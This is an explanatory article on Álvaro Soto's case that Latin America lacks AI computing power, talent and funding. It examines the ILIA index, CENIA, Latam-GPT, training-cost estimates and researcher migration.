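# Álvaro Soto on Latin America's shortages of AI computing power, talent and data

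## Who Álvaro Soto is and what he argues

Álvaro Soto is a Chilean computer scientist and the founding director of Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA), a non-profit research centre. He argues that Latin America is falling further behind in AI, that its governments write AI strategies without paying for them, and that its countries can help shape the technology only if they work together. He has made this case in interviews, talks and forewords to the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA), a yearly comparison of countries that CENIA produces with the United Nations Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC).

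### Career and CENIA

Soto studied engineering in Santiago, then took a master's degree at Louisiana State University in 1996 and a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. He joined the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile the same year and is an associate professor there, according to ANID's *Alvaro Marcelo Soto Arriaza*, his profile at Chile's state research agency. He came to regional policy from robotics and business rather than economics or government. Many of his papers concern robots that find their way around buildings, programs that recognise faces, or an X-ray system that detects fish bones. He also co-founded Zippedi, whose robots check supermarket shelves. The company operates in six countries, according to TICAL's *Álvaro Soto* (2025), a conference biography.

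CENIA grew out of Chile's 2021 national AI policy, the country's first. Diario Oficial (2025), the government gazette, lists the centre's creation among the measures that followed the policy. Soto was one of the specialists who helped draw up the policy, according to Mediabanco, a Chilean news site. His project won the science ministry's competition for the new centre, beating other consortia in a field of 28, CENIA (2021) reported at its inauguration. Four Chilean universities, including Soto's, founded the centre. Euronews (2026) describes it as a private corporation with public funding.

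Soto no longer runs the centre. In February 2026, when CENIA launched the regional language model Latam-GPT, Chile's promotional site, Marca Chile (2026), still called him CENIA's director. On 20 October, the telecommunications news site TeleSemana (2026) called him founding director, though it described his colleague Pablo Barceló only as a principal investigator. Ten days later, Zecchetto (2026) introduced Barceló as the new director in *Los planes del nuevo director del Cenia*, published in the newspaper Diario Financiero. The handover therefore took place between February and the end of October 2026, and Soto made nearly all the statements reported below while he was director.

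### What it takes to build a language model

Soto's claims about shortages rest on a few technical ideas. A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its makers first cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model consists of parameters, numbers that determine which token it predicts next. During training, the model predicts the next token throughout a collection of text, and a procedure compares each prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual token more likely. Soto (2023) uses faces to explain the principle in *The revolution of artificial intelligence*, a column on ChatGPT. He writes that nobody can tell a computer what a face is, so researchers show it thousands of pictures with faces and thousands without. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer people's requests.

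Both stages need compute, meaning processing capacity, and most of it comes from graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out a great many multiplications at once. Latam-GPT gives a sense of scale. It has more than 70 billion parameters, according to the Chilean outlet TVR, and its builders used more than 300 billion tokens of Spanish and Portuguese, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026). A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

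6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ operations.

One GPU sustaining 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about ten years for one pass through that text, and a hundred would need a little over five weeks. Inference takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a single answer needs very little compute, and the total grows with the number of users. A country can therefore have enough compute to run models but far too little to train them.

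### The index behind the argument

Much of Soto's evidence comes from ILIA. The first edition, in 2023, covered 12 countries; the 2024 and 2025 editions covered 19, and the 2026 edition covers 20. The index has three dimensions: enabling factors (infrastructure, data and human talent); research, development and adoption (scientific publications, start-ups and the use of AI); and governance (national strategies, regulation and participation in international bodies).

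These are calculated from individual measurements, 76 of them in *ILIA 2024* (2024) and more than a hundred a year later. The index converts each measurement to a score between 0 and 100, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. It scores some measurements against the other countries in the index, some against the world level and others against a theoretical value. Suppose the best-equipped country in the region had 10 GPUs per million people and the best in the world had 200. The regional leader would score 100 when compared with the region, but 5 when compared with the world. The index's makers warn readers that the scores are not percentages. This applies to Chile's 71.4 points in 2026, which put it ahead of Brazil (68.4) and Uruguay (67).

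*Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026) also classifies countries scoring above 60 points as pioneers, those between 35 and 60 as adopters, and those below 35 as explorers. Each edition adds some measurements and modifies others, so a country's score can change even when nothing in the country has.

It is fair to ask who makes the index, because CENIA helps measure shortages that it also seeks money to fill, and it is based in the country that ranks first. Soto and three CENIA colleagues coordinated the 2025 edition with three ECLAC officials, and the European Union paid for it. In their foreword to the 2024 edition, Soto and Rodrigo Durán, the index's executive director, say that ILIA played a part in the computing investment planned by CAF, the region's development bank, which also backs Latam-GPT.

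Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, were partners in the 2024 edition. It includes a flattering case study on each: Google's undersea cable project with the Chilean state, a Microsoft project on biodiversity in the Amazon, and a teaching assistant for Brazilian schools that Amazon promotes. Amazon and Microsoft staff sat on the technical advisory committee. In October 2026 Microsoft agreed to give CENIA $250,000 in credits for Azure, its cloud service, where Latam-GPT already runs.

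These arrangements are not evidence that any figure is wrong. Many of the inputs come from outside bodies, and ECLAC shares the work. An annex to the 2025 edition explains how its makers filled gaps in the data and converted and weighted the figures, so outsiders can check the methods. The conclusions do not simply follow the makers' interests. A centre seeking funds gains from a bleak picture, yet Soto and Durán's 2025 foreword reports that doctoral programmes have increased and that the region accounts for 15 to 20 percent of the world market for AI applications. At the 2026 launch, the organisers urged governments not to depend on the technology giants, advice that a cloud company would have little reason to fund.

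Self-interest can more easily influence matters of judgement, such as what to measure, how heavily to weight it and which success stories to print. The 2024 edition openly states that the weights reflect the strategic priorities of the analysis. Chile leads Brazil by three points on a weighted total, and a modest change in the weights could plausibly reverse that. Counts, such as how many GPUs a country has, don't depend on the weights. It makes sense to trust them more than the ranking, and to look for outside confirmation where a count supports a request for money.

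### The argument

Soto gave his fullest account in RedCLARA's *Álvaro Soto, CENIA* (2025), an interview with the organisation that links Latin America's academic networks. He begins by saying that he finds it hard to imagine a field that AI cannot affect, and names health, education, industry and scientific research. The rest of his argument depends on this breadth, because if AI were just one industry among many, a region could buy what it needed from others, as most countries do with airliners.

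Soto says Latin American countries share languages, history and culture and face similar problems in education and security, which makes joint projects easier to start. Cost is another reason to collaborate, since in his view no single country in the region can supply the computing capacity that large models require. Shared languages would make a joint model useful to all the countries, but they do not settle who should pay for it or where the machines should be located.

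Soto argues that Latin America lacks urgency. He wants Latin Americans to become "active participants, not just spectators". In 2024 he and Durán called for national and regional agreements backed by a firm commitment of resources. By 2025 he saw progress in several countries and more interest in national strategies, but said the strategies lacked funds and the gap with Europe, Asia and North America was widening.

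How they might do so is the most distinctive part of the case. Soto contrasts Latin America with three powers whose approaches he and the Peruvian researcher Omar Flores compared for the 2025 index:

| Place | Its approach, as Soto describes it |
|---|---|
| United States | Protects and rewards its large technology companies |
| China | Combines state protection, extensive access to data and some open-source work |
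| Europe | Emphasises "AI factories" and regulation |
| Latin America (his proposal) | Collaborates across borders and shares openly |

Soto supports the proposal with recent history, arguing that AI grew quickly over the past two decades largely because researchers could freely use data and software, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, two toolkits for building models. That is true, but Google made TensorFlow and Meta made PyTorch, and neither company shared its data centres. Software can be copied at almost no cost without taking it from anyone else, whereas an hour of GPU time used by one team is unavailable to others. Openness has spread the methods of AI much more widely than the means of training large models, which is where Soto says the region is weakest. His proposal therefore depends mostly on its second half, cooperation, which would require governments to put money into machines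 they will not wholly control.

Soto's goal is modest. "I'm not particularly concerned about whether we become a global superpower," he told RedCLARA; he hopes that AI will make the region happier and more prosperous, and that everyone will share in the benefits. Before the launch of Latam-GPT, he spoke to the Buenos Aires Times of building capacities to gain "some independence". This goal is easier to reach than parity with the United States or China, but he still has to show why the region should build its own AI, since it might also prosper by buying AI from abroad.

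### How his emphasis changed

Before he turned to shortages, Soto spoke at CENIA's inauguration in 2021 of making Chile a cornerstone of AI development in Latin America, a more national ambition than the one he later described. In an interview with the newspaper La Tercera, which CENIA summarised, he presented automation as "more than a replacement, an empowerment". His example was Zippedi's robots, which travel about 1.2 kilometres a night and check some twenty thousand products, more than a person could. He also worried that only a few people would have access to AI and that some would use it maliciously, and he wanted to train the population against such misuse.

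Soto sounds more excited and more anxious in the 2023 column. He compared the coming burst of AI tools to the Cambrian explosion, the sudden spread of animal forms some 500 million years ago. He also wrote that systems like ChatGPT could not tell right from wrong, and that scientists should align such machines with human values and governments should regulate their harmful effects. He did not discuss money, GPUs or the rest of the region.

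Soto emphasizes these shortages more in 2024 and 2025, and his tone on regulation changes too. In the 2024 foreword, he and Durán still list regulation suited to local conditions among the things the region should work on together. A year later, they complain that the region often gives priority to regulatory debates that could hold back useful technology. Durán signed both forewords, so the shift is not Soto's alone. Some of the change also comes from differences in who was interviewing him. In 2023 Soto grumbled that 99.9 percent of his interviews were about whether machines would replace people and similar questions, whereas RedCLARA, which had helped the 2024 index find partners in other countries, asked him about regional cooperation.

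Soto has grown more cautious about AI's effect on work. In 2024 he and Durán wrote that AI was shaping up to strengthen human skills instead of replacing jobs. In 2025 he told RedCLARA that disruption of the labour market was one of his main concerns, and he called the new systems "cognitive tractors". He expects AI to make many mental tasks more efficient, as tractors did for farming when they replaced hoes and rakes, and he asks whether society as a whole will gain or only a few people. The comparison is less comforting than his language of empowerment, since tractors also eliminated much farm work. Soto does not propose a particular remedy, such as retraining or tax changes.

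He comes closest to one when he discusses education. At the launch of the 2026 index, he described AI as part of a computing revolution that began 80 years ago, and asked the audience to consider how the region should teach AI literacy so that future societies are ready for computing to become part of their lives.

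## Computing power and investment

Soto claims that Latin America's gap with richer regions is widening, that its national AI strategies lack funds, and that no single country in the region can supply the computing power that large models need. The claim about funding has the best evidence. The gap is probably widening, but this is hard to show from his own index. Whether a country can manage alone depends on how large a model it wants to train.

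### Is the gap widening?

The region produces 6.6 percent of world output and has 8.8 percent of the world's people but receives 1.12 percent of world AI investment, according to Soto, Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025*. Investment in proportion to output would be nearly six times as large. In the same volume, José Manuel Salazar-Xirinachs, the head of ECLAC, cites an ECLAC study that found a smaller gap, with the region investing a quarter of what its share of the world economy would suggest.

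Both figures show a large shortfall, though share of output is a high standard. American companies attract most of the world's private AI investment, so most other countries also receive less than their share of output, and we can't tell from the ratio how much of the problem is specific to Latin America.

Neither figure shows that the gap is widening, since that would take measurements at two dates. The 2026 index is the first to include countries from outside the region (Germany, Spain, Estonia, Portugal and Singapore), so there is no earlier comparison with them. The index's scores for different years are also not fully comparable.

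The growth in training compute supports Soto's claim better than the index does. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown several-fold a year for more than a decade. A country that doubled its GPUs every year would still fall further behind the leading developers, and few governments buy them that fast.

Soto's colleague Pablo Barceló sounds more optimistic. According to TeleSemana, he said at the launch of the 2026 index that the region was "much more mature than four years ago" but still had important gaps. He noted that 65 percent of the countries now have at least one specialised AI research centre, seven percentage points more than in the previous edition. He and Soto can both be right. If a poorer region goes from 10 GPUs per million people to 20 while a richer one goes from 100 to 400, the poorer region doubles its equipment but falls from a tenth of the richer region's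 level to a twentieth.

Mobile service already reaches 95 percent of the region's population, and 80 percent use the internet. Latecomers eventually catch up on these measures because coverage can't exceed 100 percent, but computing power has no such limit. A country can therefore gain points in the index by steadily improving connectivity while falling behind in the capacity to train models.

### Strategies and budgets

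In the 2025 edition, nine of 19 countries had a national AI strategy, three were drafting one and seven had none. Only a minority of the nine had updated their strategies, set aside a budget or made concrete plans to carry them out. A year later, 17 of the 20 countries had strategies, but only Brazil and Colombia had budgets for them, according to TeleSemana. El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026) names the same two countries. In *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA*, an account of the launch in the newspaper La Tercera, Corvalán (2026) also reports that strategies are advancing faster than their funding.

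This strongly supports Soto, though the jump from nine strategies to 17 is suspiciously large. Even if all three drafts became strategies, and Trinidad and Tobago brought one when it joined the index, the total would be 13. Either at least four more countries wrote strategies from scratch within a year, or the index's makers counted more generously.

A country can also spend money on AI when its strategy has no budget of its own. Chile is not one of the two countries with a budget, yet in June 2025 its government announced 14 billion pesos, about $15 million, for AI supercomputing. The money came through a competition run by Corfo, the state development agency. A one-off award like this can buy a machine but doesn't commit anyone to replacing it four years later, so it only partly answers the complaint Soto made to RedCLARA.

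Brazil and Colombia, too, have budgets far below those of richer countries, according to TeleSemana. Brazil also leads the region in total research and development spending, at 1.19 percent of its output.

### Who has the GPUs

Brazil has 87.7 percent of the region's GPUs and 92 percent of its processing capacity, according to *ILIA 2026* (2026), a report by the Argentine technology news site Canal-AR. The two percentages can differ because Soto and colleagues measure the number of GPUs separately from their capacity. If both refer to GPUs, the average GPU in Brazil is about 1.6 times as powerful as the average elsewhere in the region.

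Press accounts differ on how Latin America compares with other continents. TeleSemana wrote that Germany is 29 times larger, while Canal-AR reported that the five countries outside the region have, on average, about 29 times more GPUs per million people. Canal-AR's version is more plausible because it specifies what was counted and matches how the index treats countries of different sizes.

The difference between GPUs per person and total GPUs matters because Latin America has nearly eight times as many people as Germany. A country of Germany's size with 29 times as many GPUs per person as Latin America would have fewer than four times as many in total. A small, rich country such as Singapore can also sharply raise an average of five countries.

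The 2025 edition measured high-performance computing, meaning supercomputers of all kinds, in teraflops, or trillions of operations a second. It listed more than 121,000 teraflops for Brazil, 8,582 for Argentina and 7,235 for Mexico, and put Brazil's share of the region's capacity at over 90 percent. That share doesn't quite fit the other figures, which give Brazil only about 88 percent of the total for these three countries alone. The edition also put Brazil's capacity at 17 times that of the lowest country, but that is roughly its lead over Mexico, and more than half the region has no high-performance machines at all. Even with these inconsistencies, the figures show that Brazil has nearly all the region's capacity.

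Figures per person look more even, and Soto and colleagues are somewhat encouraged that Uruguay, Costa Rica and Colombia do well on GPUs by that measure. But it is a limited guide to training capacity, because a country of three and a half million people can rank high with a machine far too small to train a large model. Argentina gets the maximum score for CPU capacity per inhabitant, with some 15,000 teraflops, but CPUs are general-purpose processors, and developers train large models on GPUs.

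Brazil's dominance complicates Soto's proposal to share compute. If the other countries pooled their processing capacity with Brazil's, Brazil would have access to about 9 percent more than it has now, and the others to more than twelve times as much. Sharing the existing machines would therefore mean, in practice, that Brazil lends capacity to the others. Brazil might want something in return, such as data, specialists or money, but Soto doesn't say what.

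Connection speed is also an obstacle. When many GPUs train one model, each works on a different part of the text or of the model, and they must constantly exchange results so that they all apply the same adjustments to the parameters. This requires very fast connections, so developers usually put the GPUs in one building. A network of machines in several countries is useful for many small jobs but poorly suited to one large training run. Countries that want to train a large model together need to pay for a cluster in one place and agree on who may use it.

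### What a training run costs

The cost of compute for a model like Latam-GPT is surprisingly low. The following is a rough estimate, not a figure from CENIA. One pass through 300 billion tokens with 70 billion parameters takes 1.26 × 10²³ operations, as calculated in the previous section. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for each GPU:

1.26 × 10²³ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 3.15 × 10⁸ seconds, or 87,500 GPU-hours.

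Rental prices vary with the chip and the contract. The run costs about $260,000 at an assumed $3 an hour, $175,000 at $2 and $350,000 at $4.

That amount of text is small for a model of this size. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that about 20 tokens per parameter made the best use of a given amount of compute, or 1.4 trillion tokens for 70 billion parameters. Developers now use far more, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The last row of the table assumes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about what outside analysts estimated for Grok 4, released in 2025 by Elon Musk's company xAI.

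| Training run | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 an hour | Time on 1,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 1.26 × 10²³ | 87,500 | $260,000 | 4 days |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10²³ | 410,000 | $1.2 million | 17 days |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 million | $13 million | 6 months |
| A frontier model of 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 350 million | $1 billion | 40 years |

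The frontier run is about 4,000 times as large as one pass through Latam-GPT's text, and the largest runs of 2026 are probably even larger. The estimates leave out salaries, data preparation, failed attempts and the many smaller experiments that come before a final run, so a real project could easily cost several times as much.

Even so, Soto's claim that no single country can supply the compute is too strong for a model of Latam-GPT's size. Many governments in the region could afford $1.2 million, or even $13 million, if they cared enough about the result. Brazil could probably train one with machines already in the country. At their full rated speed of 121,000 teraflops, they would complete the smallest run in the table in about 12 days. In practice it would take longer, because real programs run more slowly and the machines have other work. Several of the most powerful belong to the oil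 company Petrobras, which uses them to look for oil and gas.

His claim is true for frontier models, but sharing doesn't solve the problem. In their 2025 foreword, Soto and Durán put public investment in data centres across the region at nearly $200 million, which would pay for about a fifth of the frontier run in the table. Cooperation helps most with mid-sized projects, which cost tens of millions of dollars and need a permanent staff and a cluster that is busy all year. A dozen countries together might be able to justify such a project, which a small country would struggle to do alone.

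### What Chile, CAF and Microsoft have promised

The best-documented public project is SCAI-Lab, a supercomputing laboratory for AI at the University of Chile. It won $7 million from Corfo for its first stage, according to *U. of Chile together with 64 institutions join forces to boost AI*, a June 2025 notice from the university's mathematical modelling centre (CMM). Its two main partners are CENIA and the national supercomputing laboratory.

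More than half the money is for computers. The rest covers part of the running costs, mainly engineers and electricity, and the partners expect to pay the remaining running costs with their own contributions and fees from users. If each GPU costs $40,000 with its share of the server and network, $3.5 million buys about 90. With those GPUs, one training pass through Latam-GPT's text would take about six weeks, but the 15-trillion-token run would take more than five years.

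At the time of the notice, the partners still had to set up a corporation to own the laboratory before buying and installing the equipment. In October 2026, Corvalán still reported a large infrastructure gap between Chile and the European and Asian countries in the index.

The other half of Chile's 14 billion pesos went to a centre in the Valparaíso region led by Tecnoera, a data-centre company. According to Inria Chile (2025), the Chilean branch of a French research institute, this centre will concentrate on inference for businesses, universities and public bodies, while SCAI-Lab will handle intensive training. But Ginés Guerrero, who runs the national supercomputing laboratory, said that SCAI-Lab would offer training and, "as a priority", large-scale inference. If he is right, Chile's new public machines will do less for training than one would expect from their budget.

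The University of Tarapacá, in Chile's far north, is one of the seven institutions leading SCAI-Lab. The lab's 65 members include universities, companies and foundations from all over Chile, but none from neighbouring countries. Inria Chile promises a scheme for sharing supercomputers with France.

Soto is asking for regional cooperation of the kind Chile has organised nationally. CAF, the development bank, is an obvious candidate to pay for a machine that no single government would own. But the computing investment that Soto and Durán mentioned in 2024 was only a plan, and a regional cluster would still need a host and rules for sharing its computing time. A ministerial conference at ECLAC in December 2026 sought closer collaboration so that the region would capture some of AI's value instead of merely using the technology, according to 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración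 para dar impulso a la IA* (2026).

Private companies have announced much larger sums, more than $8 billion for data centres over the next decade. This money may add little training capacity if it goes to ordinary cloud data centres, which store files and run applications. IDB Invest, the private-sector arm of the Inter-American Development Bank, distinguishes these from "AI factories", which have large clusters of GPUs for training and running models.

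Latam-GPT runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, a separate matter from where CENIA trained it. TeleSemana reported that the October 2026 agreement with Microsoft lasts two years, but that its first phase, which provides the $250,000 in credits, ends in February 2027. Microsoft is providing cloud capacity rather than cash, along with technical help from its AI for Good Lab. At $3 an hour, the credits would pay for about 83,000 GPU-hours, almost enough for one pass through the model's training text, or for 29 GPUs running continuously for four months.

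In 2025 Soto described Latam-GPT as a project with a shared computing network. The Azure credits are a sensible option for a centre with little money, but they don't provide hardware that CENIA can keep, and when they run out it will have to find funding or another host.

### Katz's objection

Raúl Katz, a telecommunications economist formerly at Columbia University, sounded less worried about computing power at the launch of the 2026 index. He said the region has enough infrastructure to process the inference expected around the end of the decade. He thinks the region's strength is its people and that it does not yet have the scale for the data-centre business. He wants plans for bringing AI into the region's industries, together with governance and transparency.

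A rough calculation makes his view plausible. Suppose 10 million people each ask a 70-billion-parameter model ten questions a day, and each answer has 500 tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, the answers would take 7 × 10²¹ operations a day. About 200 GPUs could perform these at the speed assumed above. Inference is usually less efficient than training, so the real number of GPUs might be several times higher, but a medium-sized country could still obtain that many.

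Demand from business is also modest so far. According to the 2026 index, 27.6 percent of large companies use AI, compared with 12.8 percent of medium-sized companies and 6.8 percent of small ones.

People in the region also use AI without much local hardware. TeleSemana quotes Microsoft estimates for the second quarter of 2026 that put use among working-age people at 29.7 percent in Costa Rica and 24 percent in Chile, compared with 18.8 percent worldwide. Brazil trailed both countries at 20.2 percent despite having nearly all the region's GPUs, which suggests that local computing power does not determine who benefits from AI.

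The weak point in Katz's forecast is how much each person will use AI. An AI agent working on a long task can use hundreds of times as many tokens as a short answer. If ordinary office workers start running agents all day, the number of GPUs needed would rise from 200 to tens of thousands, and a forecast based on chatbot use would be far too low. TeleSemana's account of his talk gives no figures for expected demand or available capacity, so it is hard to know how much margin for error he allowed.

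Katz's forecast, however, is about running models, while Soto's claim about large models is mainly about building them. Inference can run on many separate machines because each user's question can be processed independently, but a large training run needs hundreds or thousands of closely connected GPUs at once. The forecast therefore doesn't refute Soto's claim, but it does make spending on training harder to justify, because a government that can already run good foreign models will want to know what it gains by building one.

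Part of the answer depends on how well regional models perform, which the section on Latam-GPT covers. The rest depends on how much the hardware is used, because a cluster that trains one model and then sits idle is a bad purchase even if the model is good. Installing a GPU for $40,000 costs as much as renting one at $3 an hour for about 13,300 hours, or a year and a half of continuous work. If the GPU lasts four years, buying is cheaper only if it is busy at least 38 percent of the time, and the threshold is higher once electricity and engineers are included.

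Before buying machines, governments could ask universities, companies and public agencies which training jobs they would run each year, how large those jobs are, and whether rented machines would do just as well. Training on confidential health records, for instance, might justify paying more for a local cluster. Chile's government could start by checking the length of the queue for GPUs at the national supercomputing laboratory in Santiago, which has served the country's scientists for 15 years.

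## Training and keeping AI researchers

Soto appears to have said little in public about researchers leaving Latin America. His clearest statement is in the foreword to the 2025 index he produced with colleagues, where he and Durán write that the region has fallen further behind the world average in AI talent since 2022 and is losing talent faster. They hope for a model that "shares talent rather than competes for it". In their foreword a year earlier, they called for training advanced specialists. In his interview with RedCLARA, Soto praised Costa Rica for strengthening its training programmes and did not mention emigration.

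His co-author, Durán Rojas, has been more direct. He said the challenge was to retain people as well as train them, in a slide presentation titled *Talento y trabajo para la inteligencia artificial en América Latina*. ECLAC's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index*, the programme of an October 2025 conference, lists a panel on brain drain with speakers from LinkedIn, the Organization of American States and three Chilean bodies concerned with training workers. The panel had no university researchers, and Soto was not on it.

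The evidence for a brain drain comes mainly from the index. Its findings are the team's, and Soto may not have argued each of them himself.

### How the index measures talent

Human talent makes up 30 percent of the enabling factors, which make up 40 percent of a country's total score. Within talent, the index's makers give 40 percent of the weight to school education and English, 30 percent to skills in the workforce and 30 percent to master's and doctoral programmes. Postgraduate programmes therefore determine very little of the total:

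0.40 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.036, or 3.6 percent.

Research output belongs to another part of the index and counts for 14 percent. Migration has no weight, so a country can climb the ranking by opening doctoral programmes even if all the graduates emigrate. Soto and colleagues analyse some measures based on LinkedIn data separately from the scores because the data do not cover enough countries.

The workforce measure is the share of LinkedIn members whose profiles list AI engineering skills, such as machine learning. Net migration is the number of AI-skilled members who arrive in a country minus the number who leave. The research measure is the number of people who publish AI papers each year, according to the open catalogue OpenAlex, averaged over five years.

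LinkedIn profiles are convenient but rather weak evidence, because members describe themselves and nobody checks whether a person who lists machine learning can train a model. The labels also go in and out of fashion. Of the world's ten leading AI engineering skills in 2023, only two were still in the top 20 a year later, while product names such as Amazon Bedrock had moved up. The index also classifies skills inconsistently, giving generative AI tools as an example of an engineering skill in one place and treating them as basic literacy in another.

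The share of LinkedIn members with AI skills also depends on who joins the site. If many shop assistants in Brazil joined, the country's share would fall even if no engineers had left. The makers had no usable figures for Cuba, El Salvador, Honduras and Paraguay, so they estimated each country's figure statistically from other data.

Migration is even harder to measure from LinkedIn profiles. An engineer who stays in Buenos Aires but works remotely for a Californian company does not count as a loss, although no Argentine employer benefits from the work. A mathematician without a profile can leave without being counted. Most people with AI skills on LinkedIn are not researchers, so the figures cover a much larger group than the people who might build a language model.

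### What the figures show

Costa Rica, Chile and Argentina have very different strengths, as the 2025 figures from Soto and colleagues show:

| | Costa Rica | Chile | Argentina |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn members with AI engineering skills | 0.63% | 0.32% | 0.30% |
| Active AI researchers per million people | 28 | 68 | 26 |
| AI publications a year per million people | 16 | 38 | 12 |
| Accredited AI master's programmes | 1 | 23 | 14 |
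| Accredited AI doctoral programmes | 0 | 8 | 3 |

Across the 15 countries with actual LinkedIn data, the average share of members with AI engineering skills is about 0.25 percent. Costa Rica's share is more than twice that, although it has almost no accredited postgraduate programmes in AI. Peru has the region's highest proportion of graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, nearly 30 percent compared with Costa Rica's 16 percent, but only 0.19 percent of Peru's LinkedIn members have AI engineering skills. The index's makers credit Costa Rica's education and talent policies for its result. The country also hosts Intel and many service centres of foreign companies, and these employers may explain at least as much as its universities do.

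To measure how fast each country's share was changing, Soto and colleagues fitted a straight line to it from 2016 to 2024. The world's share rose by about 0.046 percentage points a year and Latin America's by 0.020. Costa Rica's rose by 0.054, slightly faster than the world's, but Israel's and Singapore's rose by 0.116 and 0.13.

These figures support the foreword's claim that the talent gap is widening. They don't show that the region is losing people, because the gap would also widen if nobody emigrated but other countries trained more specialists.

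Migration data show that most Latin American countries lose more people with AI skills than they gain, while the leading countries consistently gain them. Departures peaked in 2022, and the pattern is especially strong in Argentina and Venezuela. But millions of Venezuelans of every occupation have left since the mid-2010s, and Argentina's inflation approached 95 percent in 2022. Without a comparison with doctors or civil engineers, it is hard to say how much of this loss is related to AI.

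Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, the number of active AI researchers in the region rose 15 percent, from 20,082 to 23,191, while the number who publish on AI consistently rose less than 3 percent, from 3,356 to 3,446. Many people are trying AI research, but so far few are making a career of it. Some of the newcomers may need more time. Others may have gone abroad, moved to industry or written one paper that used AI in another field.

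Brazil, Mexico, Colombia, Chile and Argentina have 90 percent of the consistent group, and Brazil and Chile supply 82 percent of the region's authors in the main programmes of the top AI conferences.

The number of doctoral programmes is growing much faster. Four countries had an accredited AI doctorate in the 2024 edition and eight in the 2025 edition, with 29 programmes between them. The 2026 index found AI doctorates in 14 of 20 countries. Part of the increase may come from better counting. In 2025, one table listed no accredited doctorate in Costa Rica, while another listed one doctorate there at an internationally ranked university. The index also counts programmes rather than graduates, so a doctorate with four students adds as much as one with a hundred.

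Specialised research centres have spread more slowly. In the 2026 figures, 13 countries (65 percent) have one, up from 11 a year earlier. At least one country must therefore offer an AI doctorate without a specialised centre where its graduates could work.

Eleven countries now teach AI in their school curricula, up from six, though today's pupils will not finish doctorates until well into the 2030s.

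Women made up 24.8 percent of AI researchers in 2026, up from 23.6 percent in 2025 and 19.8 percent in 2024. At the pace of the last year, they would make up half in about 21 years. On LinkedIn, AI engineering skills are on average 2.5 times as common among men as among women. Training and hiring more women would add specialists without attracting anyone back from California.

### Why people leave

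The index attributes the departure of AI specialists to limited local opportunities and low hiring rates. Its main evidence is that departures peaked in 2022, just as AI specialists became more important in new hiring. This is odd evidence for a shortage of jobs, since it suggests that local employers wanted these specialists more just as more of them were leaving.

Both facts can be true, because the hiring measure shows how much faster AI hiring grew than hiring in general, and the number of AI jobs can grow quickly while remaining small. The measure's makers also acknowledge that specialists may just have been changing employers more often. Foreign demand is another possible cause, since American technology companies were hiring heavily until mid-2022.

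Low demand from firms is nevertheless plausible. Most companies in the region do not yet use AI, and those that do can often buy a finished product instead of employing someone to build one. El Mercurio (2026) reported that participants at an event it organised with the consultancy EY agreed that Chile's universities, companies and technology developers are poorly connected. Soto sounded more optimistic in 2025, when he told RedCLARA that scientists and industry now talk more easily than they used to. This is a good start, but researchers deciding whether to stay also need job offers.

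A shortage of research posts would explain why the number of consistent researchers has hardly grown. Chile spends about 0.4 percent of its GDP on research and development, compared with an average of roughly 2.7 percent in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The Chilean government has acknowledged that working conditions are part of the problem, and Castro Gallastegui, a regional official of the science ministry, announced in a newspaper column that the government would soon present an agenda to improve them. She also celebrated a new AI doctorate in the Biobío region, which she called the first in Spanish-speaking America.

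Pay surely matters, though the index doesn't measure salaries. Leading American AI companies pay new doctoral graduates several times what a Latin American university pays a professor. That gap existed long before 2022, so it explains the peak less well than it explains why people leave. Pay is also the cause governments can do least about, because no public university will match those offers.

Colleagues and equipment attract people too. In Revista Beauchef, a University of Chile magazine, a researcher linked to a Chilean data institute who now works in Silicon Valley says the United States has more resources, but also a very large number of researchers who have to compete for them.

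The shortage of GPUs could drive away people who want to train large models, but there is little evidence that it does. Brazil has nearly all the region's computing power, yet only 0.23 percent of its LinkedIn members have AI engineering skills, slightly below the average and far below Costa Rica. It would be useful to know whether Brazil loses a smaller share of its AI PhDs than Chile does.

### Katz on the universities

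At the launch of the 2026 index, Raúl Katz criticised the region's universities for not training the professionals who will be needed. If he is right, the problem is a shortage of trained people rather than the shortage of jobs that the index's makers describe.

Both can be true of different jobs. A bank automating its paperwork needs engineers who can connect a model to its systems and check the results. It has little use for a specialist in the theory of neural networks, who may have to leave the country to find work. The LinkedIn data are consistent with this. In Argentina, Brazil and Costa Rica, between 39 and 46 percent of moves into AI work from other occupations are into data analyst jobs, which do not require a doctorate.

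Universities will struggle to follow demand closely. At the Chilean event, Gabriel Weintraub said that students had probably never graduated into a world so different from the one in which they enrolled. A course on this year's tools will be out of date by graduation, and AI now writes much of the code that junior programmers used to write. Mathematics, statistics and the ability to test whether a system works will stay useful for longer. About 80 percent of moves into AI jobs in Brazil are from scientific and technical occupations, so strengthening existing engineering degrees may achieve more than opening new AI degrees.

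### Return and collaboration

Emigration is not always a permanent loss, because people can come home with skills and contacts or work with colleagues at home while living abroad. Migration researchers call this brain circulation. Soto, for example, returned to Santiago after his doctorate in the United States. He has also done research stays at Stanford and MIT, according to TICAL.

Latam-GPT has benefited in the same way. Omar Florez (spelled "Flores" by RedCLARA), the Peruvian researcher who leads the model's training, spent more than a decade in Silicon Valley at companies including IBM, Intel and Twitter. In 2021 he served on the committee that designed Peru's first AI strategy.

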